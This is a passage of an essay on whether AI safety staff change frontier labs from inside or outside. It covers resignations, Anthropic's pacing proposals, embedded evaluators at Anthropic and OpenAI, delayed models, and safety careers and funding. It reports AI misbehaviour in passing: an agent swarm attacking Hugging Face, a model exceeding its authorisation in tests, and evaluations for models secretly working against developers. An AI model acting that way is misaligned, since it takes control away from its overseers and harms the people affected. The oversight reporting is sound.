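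Amodei gave two reasons other than Coxon for his change of mind, so the gap of four days doesn't establish that Coxon caused it. He said that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that a more capable swarm of agents, behaving as OpenAI's had at Hugging Face, could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* notes that Anthropic had made much the same plea earlier in the year. Altman similarly replied that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

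The reasons Amodei gave cannot settle whether Coxon influenced him, because a chief executive has little wish to credit an employee who has just quit and called the company irresponsible. Pachocki's essay is better evidence, because he published it two days before the thread. There is stronger evidence that the employee letter shaped Amodei's proposal than that Coxon did, since Amodei linked to the letter and took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from it.

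Coxon may still have affected the timing of Amodei's essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the timing impeccable, partly because the resignation had just made fear of AI mainstream and readers were likely to welcome the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed to Anthropic's coming stock market listing and thought it a mistake to let the leading company set the pace for everyone. But the listing doesn't clearly explain the essay, because a promise to slow down could worry investors as easily as reassure them.

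The resignation had a much clearer effect on politicians. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Lichtenberg found no comparable response to the earlier warnings he examined. But the people who could have acted quickly did not want to. On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not.

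At the end of November, the proposed ban was still a bill. Representative Greg Casar, the bill's co-author, was using it to argue that Amodei's plans did not go far enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If Congress ever passes something like it, Coxon will have a better claim to have changed the labs.

### Why people believed Coxon

Jan Leike said something similar when he left OpenAI in 2024, and his post got 6.1 million views. Sharma's letter got about a million views in two days, while Coxon's thread passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to a change in the audience. By September 2026 most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, and many blamed them for rising electricity bills, so people were willing to listen to a warning about the companies behind them.

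He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief spreading because it seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think him more credible than Leike or Sharma.

His lost shares are a better reason. An act works as a costly signal when it would be too expensive for most people who did not mean it. Suppose a reader begins by thinking it equally likely that a departing researcher is sincere and that he only wants attention. Suppose also that 20 in 100 sincere researchers would quit two months before any of their shares vested, but only 2 in 100 attention-seekers would. These numbers are invented. After seeing him quit, the reader should consider sincerity ten times as likely as attention-seeking:

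20 ÷ 2 = 10, or a probability of about 91%

If the researcher had waited until some shares vested, leaving would have cost less and more attention-seekers would have done it. If 40% of sincere researchers and 20% of attention-seekers left at that point, the ratio would fall to two and the probability that the researcher was sincere would fall to about 67%. The signal depends on the difference between the two groups, so even a large sacrifice is no evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would make it just as readily, perhaps in exchange for fame.

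Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believed his own warning, but his thread also claimed that senior people at the labs were frightened in private while choosing careful words for the press. Two of his colleagues then confirmed this, which matters because he had been at Anthropic for four months and might have misread them. Evan Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

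This agreement helped because neither man was open to the usual suspicions that he was justifying a resignation or launching a new career. Both had a financial interest in Anthropic looking competent, which made Hubinger's admission that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence more striking. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found their replies more shocking than the resignation. A third endorsement, from Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", was less independent than it looked. Lichtenberg listed Benton among Anthropic's safety researchers, but he had already left and was about to publish his own reasons.

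Even so, the three worked at the same company and hear the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than three independent judgments would be. Machine learning researchers had already expressed similar fears in a 2022 survey described by Nolan. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is higher, but in the same range of opinion.

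The case for resigning is also less obvious when people who stay agree with those who leave. The Next Web pointed out that Coxon and Hubinger accept the same facts. Coxon decided that fear of a worse competitor no longer justified carrying on, while Hubinger decided that it did. Someone persuaded by both would learn more about how worried people at the labs are, but would still not know whether to work at one.

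### Outsiders with a desk inside

Outside investigators contributed to one of Amodei's two reasons. METR published an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in August, and Amodei linked to it when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He would have known about the attack anyway, but the inquiry gave him and everyone else an account of the agents' behaviour that OpenAI had not written.

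According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, had only two days at OpenAI at first and six in total after further invitations. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

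Embedded evaluators work inside a lab for weeks or months but remain employees of another organisation, an arrangement meant to give them more time and better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both Amodei's September promise and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The promise came first, so the accord cannot explain why Anthropic made it, though it may have made the promise harder to abandon.

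Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

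These terms may be an example of outsiders changing a company's decision. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced the arrangement the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Public pressure may not explain the change, since negotiators often start by asking for more than they expect to get, but control over publication is at least a specific demand that Anthropic did not fully obtain.

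An earlier METR project, separate from the September promise, produced the most important findings so far. For about eleven weeks, its researchers studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought much of the speedup came from AI's own help. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

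Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Benton argued for outside work on the grounds that nobody can restrain what they cannot see. In this case, some of the best-informed outsiders had underestimated the speed of development until one company showed them its data.

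Other outsiders still cannot check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, full publication could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But METR wrote that readers had to trust its judgement more than it considered ideal.

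OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. In September, Altman had promised that OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The arrangements OpenAI made fall well short of that promise.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Main limits |
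|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data or model design; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and can withhold information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
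| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and the systems that monitor models | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, with limits on their conversations with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches them, they must involve the company before discussing anything substantial. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. A worried employee would be taking a risk by speaking to them. Apollo can, however, tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

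Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, that this kind of work had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. Both comments appear in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report.

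Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had let credible evaluators in at all. But he suspected that the company was retreating from Altman's stronger promise, because it cited only the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI that week over the Hugging Face attack and what the state called dozens of other losses of control. The lawsuit probably had little to do with OpenAI's decision to let the evaluators in, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes a six-week arrangement that the two sides had already negotiated.

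By 3 December Mowshowitz had concluded that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes this partly to intellectual property, which makes real openness difficult even for a well-meaning company. Altman's promise is still the clearest case in 2026 of one lab copying another's safety commitment. He made it within a day of Amodei's, but his company took two months to deliver part of it.

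Embedded evaluators are partly insiders and partly outsiders. They work among the lab's staff and see confidential material, but the lab doesn't pay them a salary, and Anthropic's rules bar them from holding its shares. The lab can also limit what they publish, which takes away some of the freedom that makes outside work attractive. Benton left Anthropic for METR at the end of August, and about six weeks later METR had people working at Anthropic.

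Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is barely independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated somebody they were auditing. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR's November findings answer some of this criticism, since METR told the public that Anthropic's own report had understated the acceleration. The objection about power still stands, because METR could not tell the company to slow down.

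### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety staff usually influence a company through ordinary work that outsiders don't see. The best candidate for an example from 2026 is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. Somebody had to design and run those tests and persuade managers to take a bad result seriously. Without the tests, OpenAI would have had less reason to hold the model back.

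OpenAI might have ignored the same result a year earlier. After the Hugging Face attack, another model that exceeded its instructions could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers, so a manager unconcerned about extinction could have made the same decision for commercial reasons. The decision may have required both the tests and the attack. If so, the staff who ran the tests did change what OpenAI did, but only because the attack had made the company willing to act on the results. There is no public account of who argued for what, so outsiders cannot tell whether particular employees changed the decision.

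Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice, voluntarily delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, which also proposed five principles for AI laws. The company had moved the start from November to January to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, many from the teams that make models more powerful, and was moving more than a hundred others.

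Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model to research how to make the next one more capable, though safety work is allowed. The pause gives people time to study the model before using it to build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter.

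A six-week delay to a planned training run is the kind of decision the strict test requires, but it is harder to explain why it happened. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes him at length. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's evidence of acceleration, the summer's break-ins, the employee letter, Coxon's thread and arguments among the staff all came before the delay, and Amodei had been worried about several of the same issues since at least September.

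Resignations alone cannot explain the direction of Anthropic's decisions. The company gave up its pledge to pause unilaterally two weeks after Sharma left, then unilaterally delayed a model less than three months after Coxon and Benton left. The evidence of danger changed most between February and November, along with the number of people inside and outside the company who were willing to talk about it.

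Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one rival did not slow its releases during Anthropic's delay. The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic had just listed on the stock market, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out. Investors may have cared more about the essay's description of how quickly Claude was helping the company replace software it used to buy.

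Amodei thinks people influence the labs most when they choose where to work. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a researcher can put pressure on a lab without working there.

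His is the only account of this, and it makes his strategy look good. Mowshowitz liked the idea but suspected that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rival companies a false idea of what recruits care about. A rival can also respond by overstating how closely it follows the practice. Still, the mechanism would help explain why labs care what a small number of safety researchers think of them. Skilled people are scarce, and a company learns something when they turn down an offer, even if they never post about it.

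## How the split has shaped careers

Amodei describes researchers putting pressure on labs by turning down job offers, which assumes they have several. The best-known people who left labs over safety mostly found good work elsewhere. Newcomers have less choice, and some work outside the labs mainly because no lab has hired them.

### Where the best-known leavers went

Daniel Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. The project has also helped newer researchers start their careers. Around the start of 2026, Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, said that a former MATS fellow had been lead author on the project's latest forecast. MATS is a large training programme for safety researchers, and Kidd was speaking on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

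The table sets Kokotajlo beside others who left a lab, and beside Joe Carlsmith, who moved into one from a funder of outside work.

| Person | Moved from | Moved to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Policy advocacy and the AI Futures Project | The Decoder, on the advocacy |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Policy work outside the industry | PC Gamer |
| Richard Ngo | OpenAI, 2024 | Independent research | Transformer |
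| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, 2024 | Planned to continue safety work outside | Futurism |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, 2024 | Independent writing | Nolan |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, 2026 | METR | Rai |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, as co-lead of Alignment Science | The Cognitive Revolution |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic | Fortune |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Anthropic | Carlsmith |

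Nobody in the table had to give up working on AI. Leike had publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, and a competitor still gave him a senior job. OpenAI's troubles may have helped Anthropic hire. In May 2024, after the former board member Helen Toner accused Altman of misleading the board, Lazzaro (2024) wrote in Fortune that distrust of Altman might be helping rivals attract researchers.

80,000 Hours warns that when people leave the industry altogether, governments and independent evaluators may worry about hiring them because of their history at a lab, especially if they still own shares in it. Someone who keeps the shares for financial security may therefore have trouble getting the outside jobs that most need lab experience. Anthropic, for example, bans share ownership by the evaluators it hosts.

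The table is still a poor guide to what would happen to an ordinary employee. The people in it are easy to trace because they were senior or because reporters covered their departures. An engineer who quit quietly, spent a year looking for safety work and then took a job at a bank would not appear in it, nor would people who left against their will. In October 2026 thezvi reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson resigned. Their next jobs would be a better test of whether leaving a lab limits a person's career. It is also early to judge Benton, who left only in August. A fair study would follow everyone who left a lab's safety teams in a given year.

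### How the advice to newcomers changed

In its first guide to working at leading AI labs, from June 2023, 80,000 Hours said that many jobs there had a high potential to reduce the risks from AI. In the current guide, mostly from August 2024, it says this only of "some roles", and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours said it had decided in May 2024 to rewrite the guide because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about working for these companies.

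80,000 Hours changed its advice most for jobs unrelated to safety. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of the guide, said that such a job at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, and that 80,000 Hours listed these jobs mainly for that reason. Six months later the organisation advised people to avoid them, from building more powerful models to marketing and human resources, unless they trusted the company enough to "feel awesome" about it.

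The rewrite kept the argument that a lab job is good preparation for later work. 80,000 Hours thinks that skills, contacts and a respected employer on a CV can matter more early in a career than the immediate good a job does, because junior staff usually achieve little and have many years left to use what they learn. The essay *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that labs have an unusual concentration of talented colleagues and mentors, who improve a researcher's work. Most of the people in the table took this route, whether or not they planned to. Their years at a lab are partly why journalists and officials listen to them, so their success after leaving is also some evidence for joining a lab.

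80,000 Hours warns applicants that it has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try out for other roles during the hiring process. It advises them to judge a company by commitments that require sacrifice and to discount what its staff say, since most are honest but got their jobs partly because they believe in the company. It recommends the website AI Lab Watch for comparing companies. The site ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third when 80,000 Hours wrote its guide, but a 2025 headcount of the field listed only one full-time worker there. Much of the guide's account of the companies also stops in 2025, so it is more useful for working out what to ask than for judging a particular employer.

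### The dispute over OpenAI's vacancies

80,000 Hours had removed one lab vacancy from its job board after an earlier complaint. On 3 July 2024, Raemon asked the organisation to drop OpenAI from the job board, calling it probably the largest channel of talent from effective altruism (*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*). Raemon cited OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, the agreements that had silenced former staff, and Toner's account of how Altman treated OpenAI's board.

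Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI. But they would need to get on with its managers while keeping their own moral judgement, and to recognise when a project labelled as safety would mainly improve the next product. A job board shows everyone the same advertisement, so it cannot select for those abilities. Raemon therefore did not object to 80,000 Hours publishing a long article on whether to work at a lab, despite disagreeing with it.

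Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied within two hours. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but he did not see a listing as an endorsement of the employer. After the previous month's news, he had cut the OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. He thought the security jobs were worth doing even if the company was reckless, since the world is better off if nobody steals its models. He wrote that the safety jobs could also be valuable, even if the people in them had little political power.

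Raemon set the security jobs aside and asked how Barnes would recognise a fake safety job. OpenAI was then advertising for an alignment researcher to run machine learning experiments, write clean code and help design ways of using language models in alignment research. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this was really capabilities work with a safety label.

Barnes answered that he judged jobs by the team's stated purpose. He would stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or rewrote its goals to focus less on safety. He did not expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Raemon thought this was far too trusting of a company that had just broken a public promise about computing power for safety research.

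Outsiders can apply Barnes's test, but it is slow. A recruit could spend a year on product work before the board noticed that the team had published nothing. Raemon's standard would protect recruits sooner, though OpenAI could hardly have met it. Raemon doubted that a new safety team or an apology would mean much, and gave Altman's departure as an example of something that would.

Another participant, who organised AI safety groups, threatened to tell people not to trust 80,000 Hours until it put warning labels on the listings. Barnes conceded that the listings' existing notice was too vague and said he would probably fix it within days. OpenAI's jobs stayed on the board. 80,000 Hours published the stricter guide that August, but it had decided on the rewrite two months before Raemon's post, so the dispute did not cause the change. The current guide still links to a list of vacancies at frontier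 companies.

### Where trainees end up

Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to do a few months of research under an experienced mentor. One of these, MATS, runs for twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as METR, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. When recruiting for summer 2026, it said about 80% of its 446 past fellows were working directly in AI safety or security. About a tenth had co-founded safety organisations or start-ups, including Apollo Research.

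Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. The share who stayed in the field was about the same as MATS reports, and most of those who stayed worked for nonprofits. Clay warns that he worked quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as safety work. His sample also includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and they may have done better than those who don't.

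When a reader asked how many of these people were now making AI more powerful, Clay estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the explicit safety teams. That is a small share for programmes that critics suspect of supplying the labs with staff. The estimate leaves out fellows who joined a lab's safety team, and people who think safety teams' work mostly helps the product would count them too.

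A small group of MATS trainees who stayed on for an extension of the programme in 2024 shows how little choice newcomers can have. Most of them hoped to work at a frontier lab, but MATS later found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. By December 2024, a third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. The debate about whether to work inside or outside a lab would have been of limited use to them. Labs have grown a great deal since then and may have hired more trainees.

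Just over 11% of the alumni in Clay's data went on to another fellowship, which means at least a few more months without a permanent job. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary, Kidd tells applicants that they effectively need some finished research before MATS will take them. Safety organisations have mostly wanted people who can develop an existing line of research through experiments. AI coding tools are starting to change this by making the engineering easier, so employers are becoming more interested in other skills.

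### How many people work on each side, and what they earn

The labs do not publish a count of their safety staff, and nobody has an exact one. When they declined to give Olson numbers for her March 2026 column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, she asked the London firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people in safety-related jobs. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

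Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and people who look for bugs in return for rewards, but it probably still missed some employees. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number who work on reducing risks, because safety was part of every key team's work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said their numbers were too low, but none of the three offered a better one. Glass.ai did the count before Anthropic decided that autumn to move more than a hundred technical staff into safety and related work.

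The most detailed count of the whole field, from September 2025, lists about 600 full-time workers in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and campaigning. It covers organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, and its figures are estimates of each organisation's safety staff based on its website. The entries for the labs add up to only about 110 people, which leaves roughly 1,000 outside.

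Readers quickly found problems with the list. Someone at a Berkeley research centre thought it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed. Someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. One organisation appears twice. Many Chinese groups are missing, and so are academics who work on safety but do not describe themselves that way.

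About a tenth of the AI safety field worked inside the labs, according to the 2025 figures. The share rises to more than a quarter if Glass.ai's number is used for the labs, but this combines a broad definition of safety work inside the labs with a narrower one outside. Both counts suggest that most people who work full-time on AI safety do so outside the labs, and that safety staff are a small minority of the people in the labs.

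Lab jobs pay much better than most outside ones. 80,000 Hours says that government institutes have trouble competing for recruits because they cannot match the companies' pay. Kokotajlo, for example, had been at OpenAI for roughly two years when he risked equity worth nearly $2 million. That is about $1 million a year on top of his salary, though part of it was probably growth in the company's value. A MATS fellow gets a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, plus housing and meals. This compares an established researcher with a trainee, so the usual gap between similar jobs must be much smaller.

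### Who pays for outside work

Many outsiders depend on a small number of donors instead of a lab salary. Transformer notes that many of the field's leading figures share donors and speak at the same effective altruism conferences. If a large donor lost interest in a kind of research, several organisations could therefore lose funding at once. Independent researchers, who made up a third of that 2024 MATS group, are especially exposed if they live from one grant to the next.

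Some of the donors also have close ties to the labs. Karnofsky co-founded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which discloses in a footnote that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't seem to have stopped 80,000 Hours from criticising either company, but readers who want advice from someone with no connection to a lab have few places to look.

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, described a smaller loop of this kind when he interviewed Kidd. Labenz had donated to MATS and supported it as an adviser to another funder, and MATS had become a sponsor of his podcast. He joked that they were in a "circular flow of funds". Such an overlap does little harm when the host announces it at the start. It would matter much more at METR, where some staff have social ties to the companies METR examines.

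Lab employees may become important donors, as Coxon has promised to do. Anthropic's listing will let many of its staff sell shares, and some have long planned to give money to AI safety. Their donations could make outside groups less dependent on the old funders. But a group that came to rely on these donations would have a financial reason to hope that Anthropic's share price stayed high.

Outsiders also need access to models, which money alone cannot buy. A MATS fellow's $12,000 computing budget covers experiments on models anyone can download, but not training anything close to a lab's newest system. So far the labs have let only a few organisations study unreleased models, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* (September 2026) described METR as having a "monopoly on trust". A researcher who wants to examine the most advanced systems without joining a lab therefore has very few possible employers.

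Defenders of outside work can reply that these limits are loosening as the field grows. The 2025 count found about 1,100 people in the field, up from its author's figure of about 400 for 2022. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the four groups that OpenAI admitted as assessors in November 2026, all started in 2023 or later and had an estimated 94 staff in total in 2025. The largest employer in the count was the UK's AI Security Institute, with about 75 people, which needs no donors because the government funds it.

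The labs have probably grown faster than the safety field. In the 2025 count, technical safety staff increased by about 21% a year, while one reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grew by 30% to 40%. A bigger field also isn't necessarily more independent if the same donors fund most of it. But a safety researcher who leaves a lab today can choose among several established employers, most of which did not exist when Paul Christiano left OpenAI.

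### Campaigning as a job

For a long time, most outside careers involved persuading experts and officials in private. According to Transformer, people in the field avoided publicity because they feared it would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some grounds for this fear, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. They also thought money and private meetings achieved more than newspaper articles.

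Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits their approach with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the founding of the UK institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. President Trump later cancelled Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Meanwhile, a network of political funds that supports fast AI development launched with more than $100 million.

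Some people in AI safety were already unhappy with working out of sight. In a survey of 17 prominent experts, conducted around 2024, a common complaint was that the field was too insular. Ngo, one of the leavers in the table, argued that the field had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals and too little into its public image.

Public campaigning has attracted people with other backgrounds. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI's American branch, began his career in environmental policy. He concluded from climate campaigning that a movement should not trust an industry or let it set the terms of debate, and he objected to safety people who still divided AI companies into good and bad ones. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, after a short PauseAI protest had seemed to him too easy to ignore.

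Few people in the field have wanted to join the protesters. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has said that her protests are often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The March 2026 rally outside Anthropic was small too. Still, PauseAI had 20 full-time workers in the 2025 headcount, about as many as Apollo Research, so some people were already paid to campaign.

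Critics of mass campaigning worry that it would damage the rest of the field. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, argued that a popular movement would promote unworkable policies and cause the public to associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, who gave up climate activism for AI safety in 2021, expected an alliance with other opponents of AI to fill up with passionate people who misunderstood the problem, citing arguments over data centres' water use as an example. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a member of Stop AI, though the group condemned violence. Such an incident can harm the reputation of uninvolved campaigners and might make a government institute reluctant to hire them.

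Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements at Social Change Lab, thinks confrontational protest can help or harm its cause. Her group found that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular but raised interest in home insulation so much that more moderate organisations won changes in policy. If AI protests worked like that, they would make people in quieter jobs outside the labs more effective, and the protesters might get little credit.

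The demand for campaigners rose sharply in September 2026. The writer Jasmine Sun told ChinaTalk that the more technocratic safety people had long hesitated to deal with figures such as Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson, while many on the left had distrusted the safety people as part of Silicon Valley. Public anger about data centres and the attack on Hugging Face then brought the two sides together. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, and Nate Soares, a veteran campaigner against superintelligence, appeared on Carlson's show. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that month, according to thezvi, about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had arranged with one.

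More organisations now treat this work as a career. In December 2026 Wiblin called putting pressure on AI companies "a real job". Besides staff who object from inside, he wanted investigative journalists, experts who can explain what a company has done wrong, and advocates who make sure the public hears about it. He argued that events were moving too fast to wait for legislation. Less than three years earlier, his employer, 80,000 Hours, had listed non-safety jobs at OpenAI. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz had suggested in *AI #195* that readers get involved by joining that day's protest outside Anthropic or working for a member of Congress.

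These jobs depend on the public staying interested. In September the pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues he tracked.
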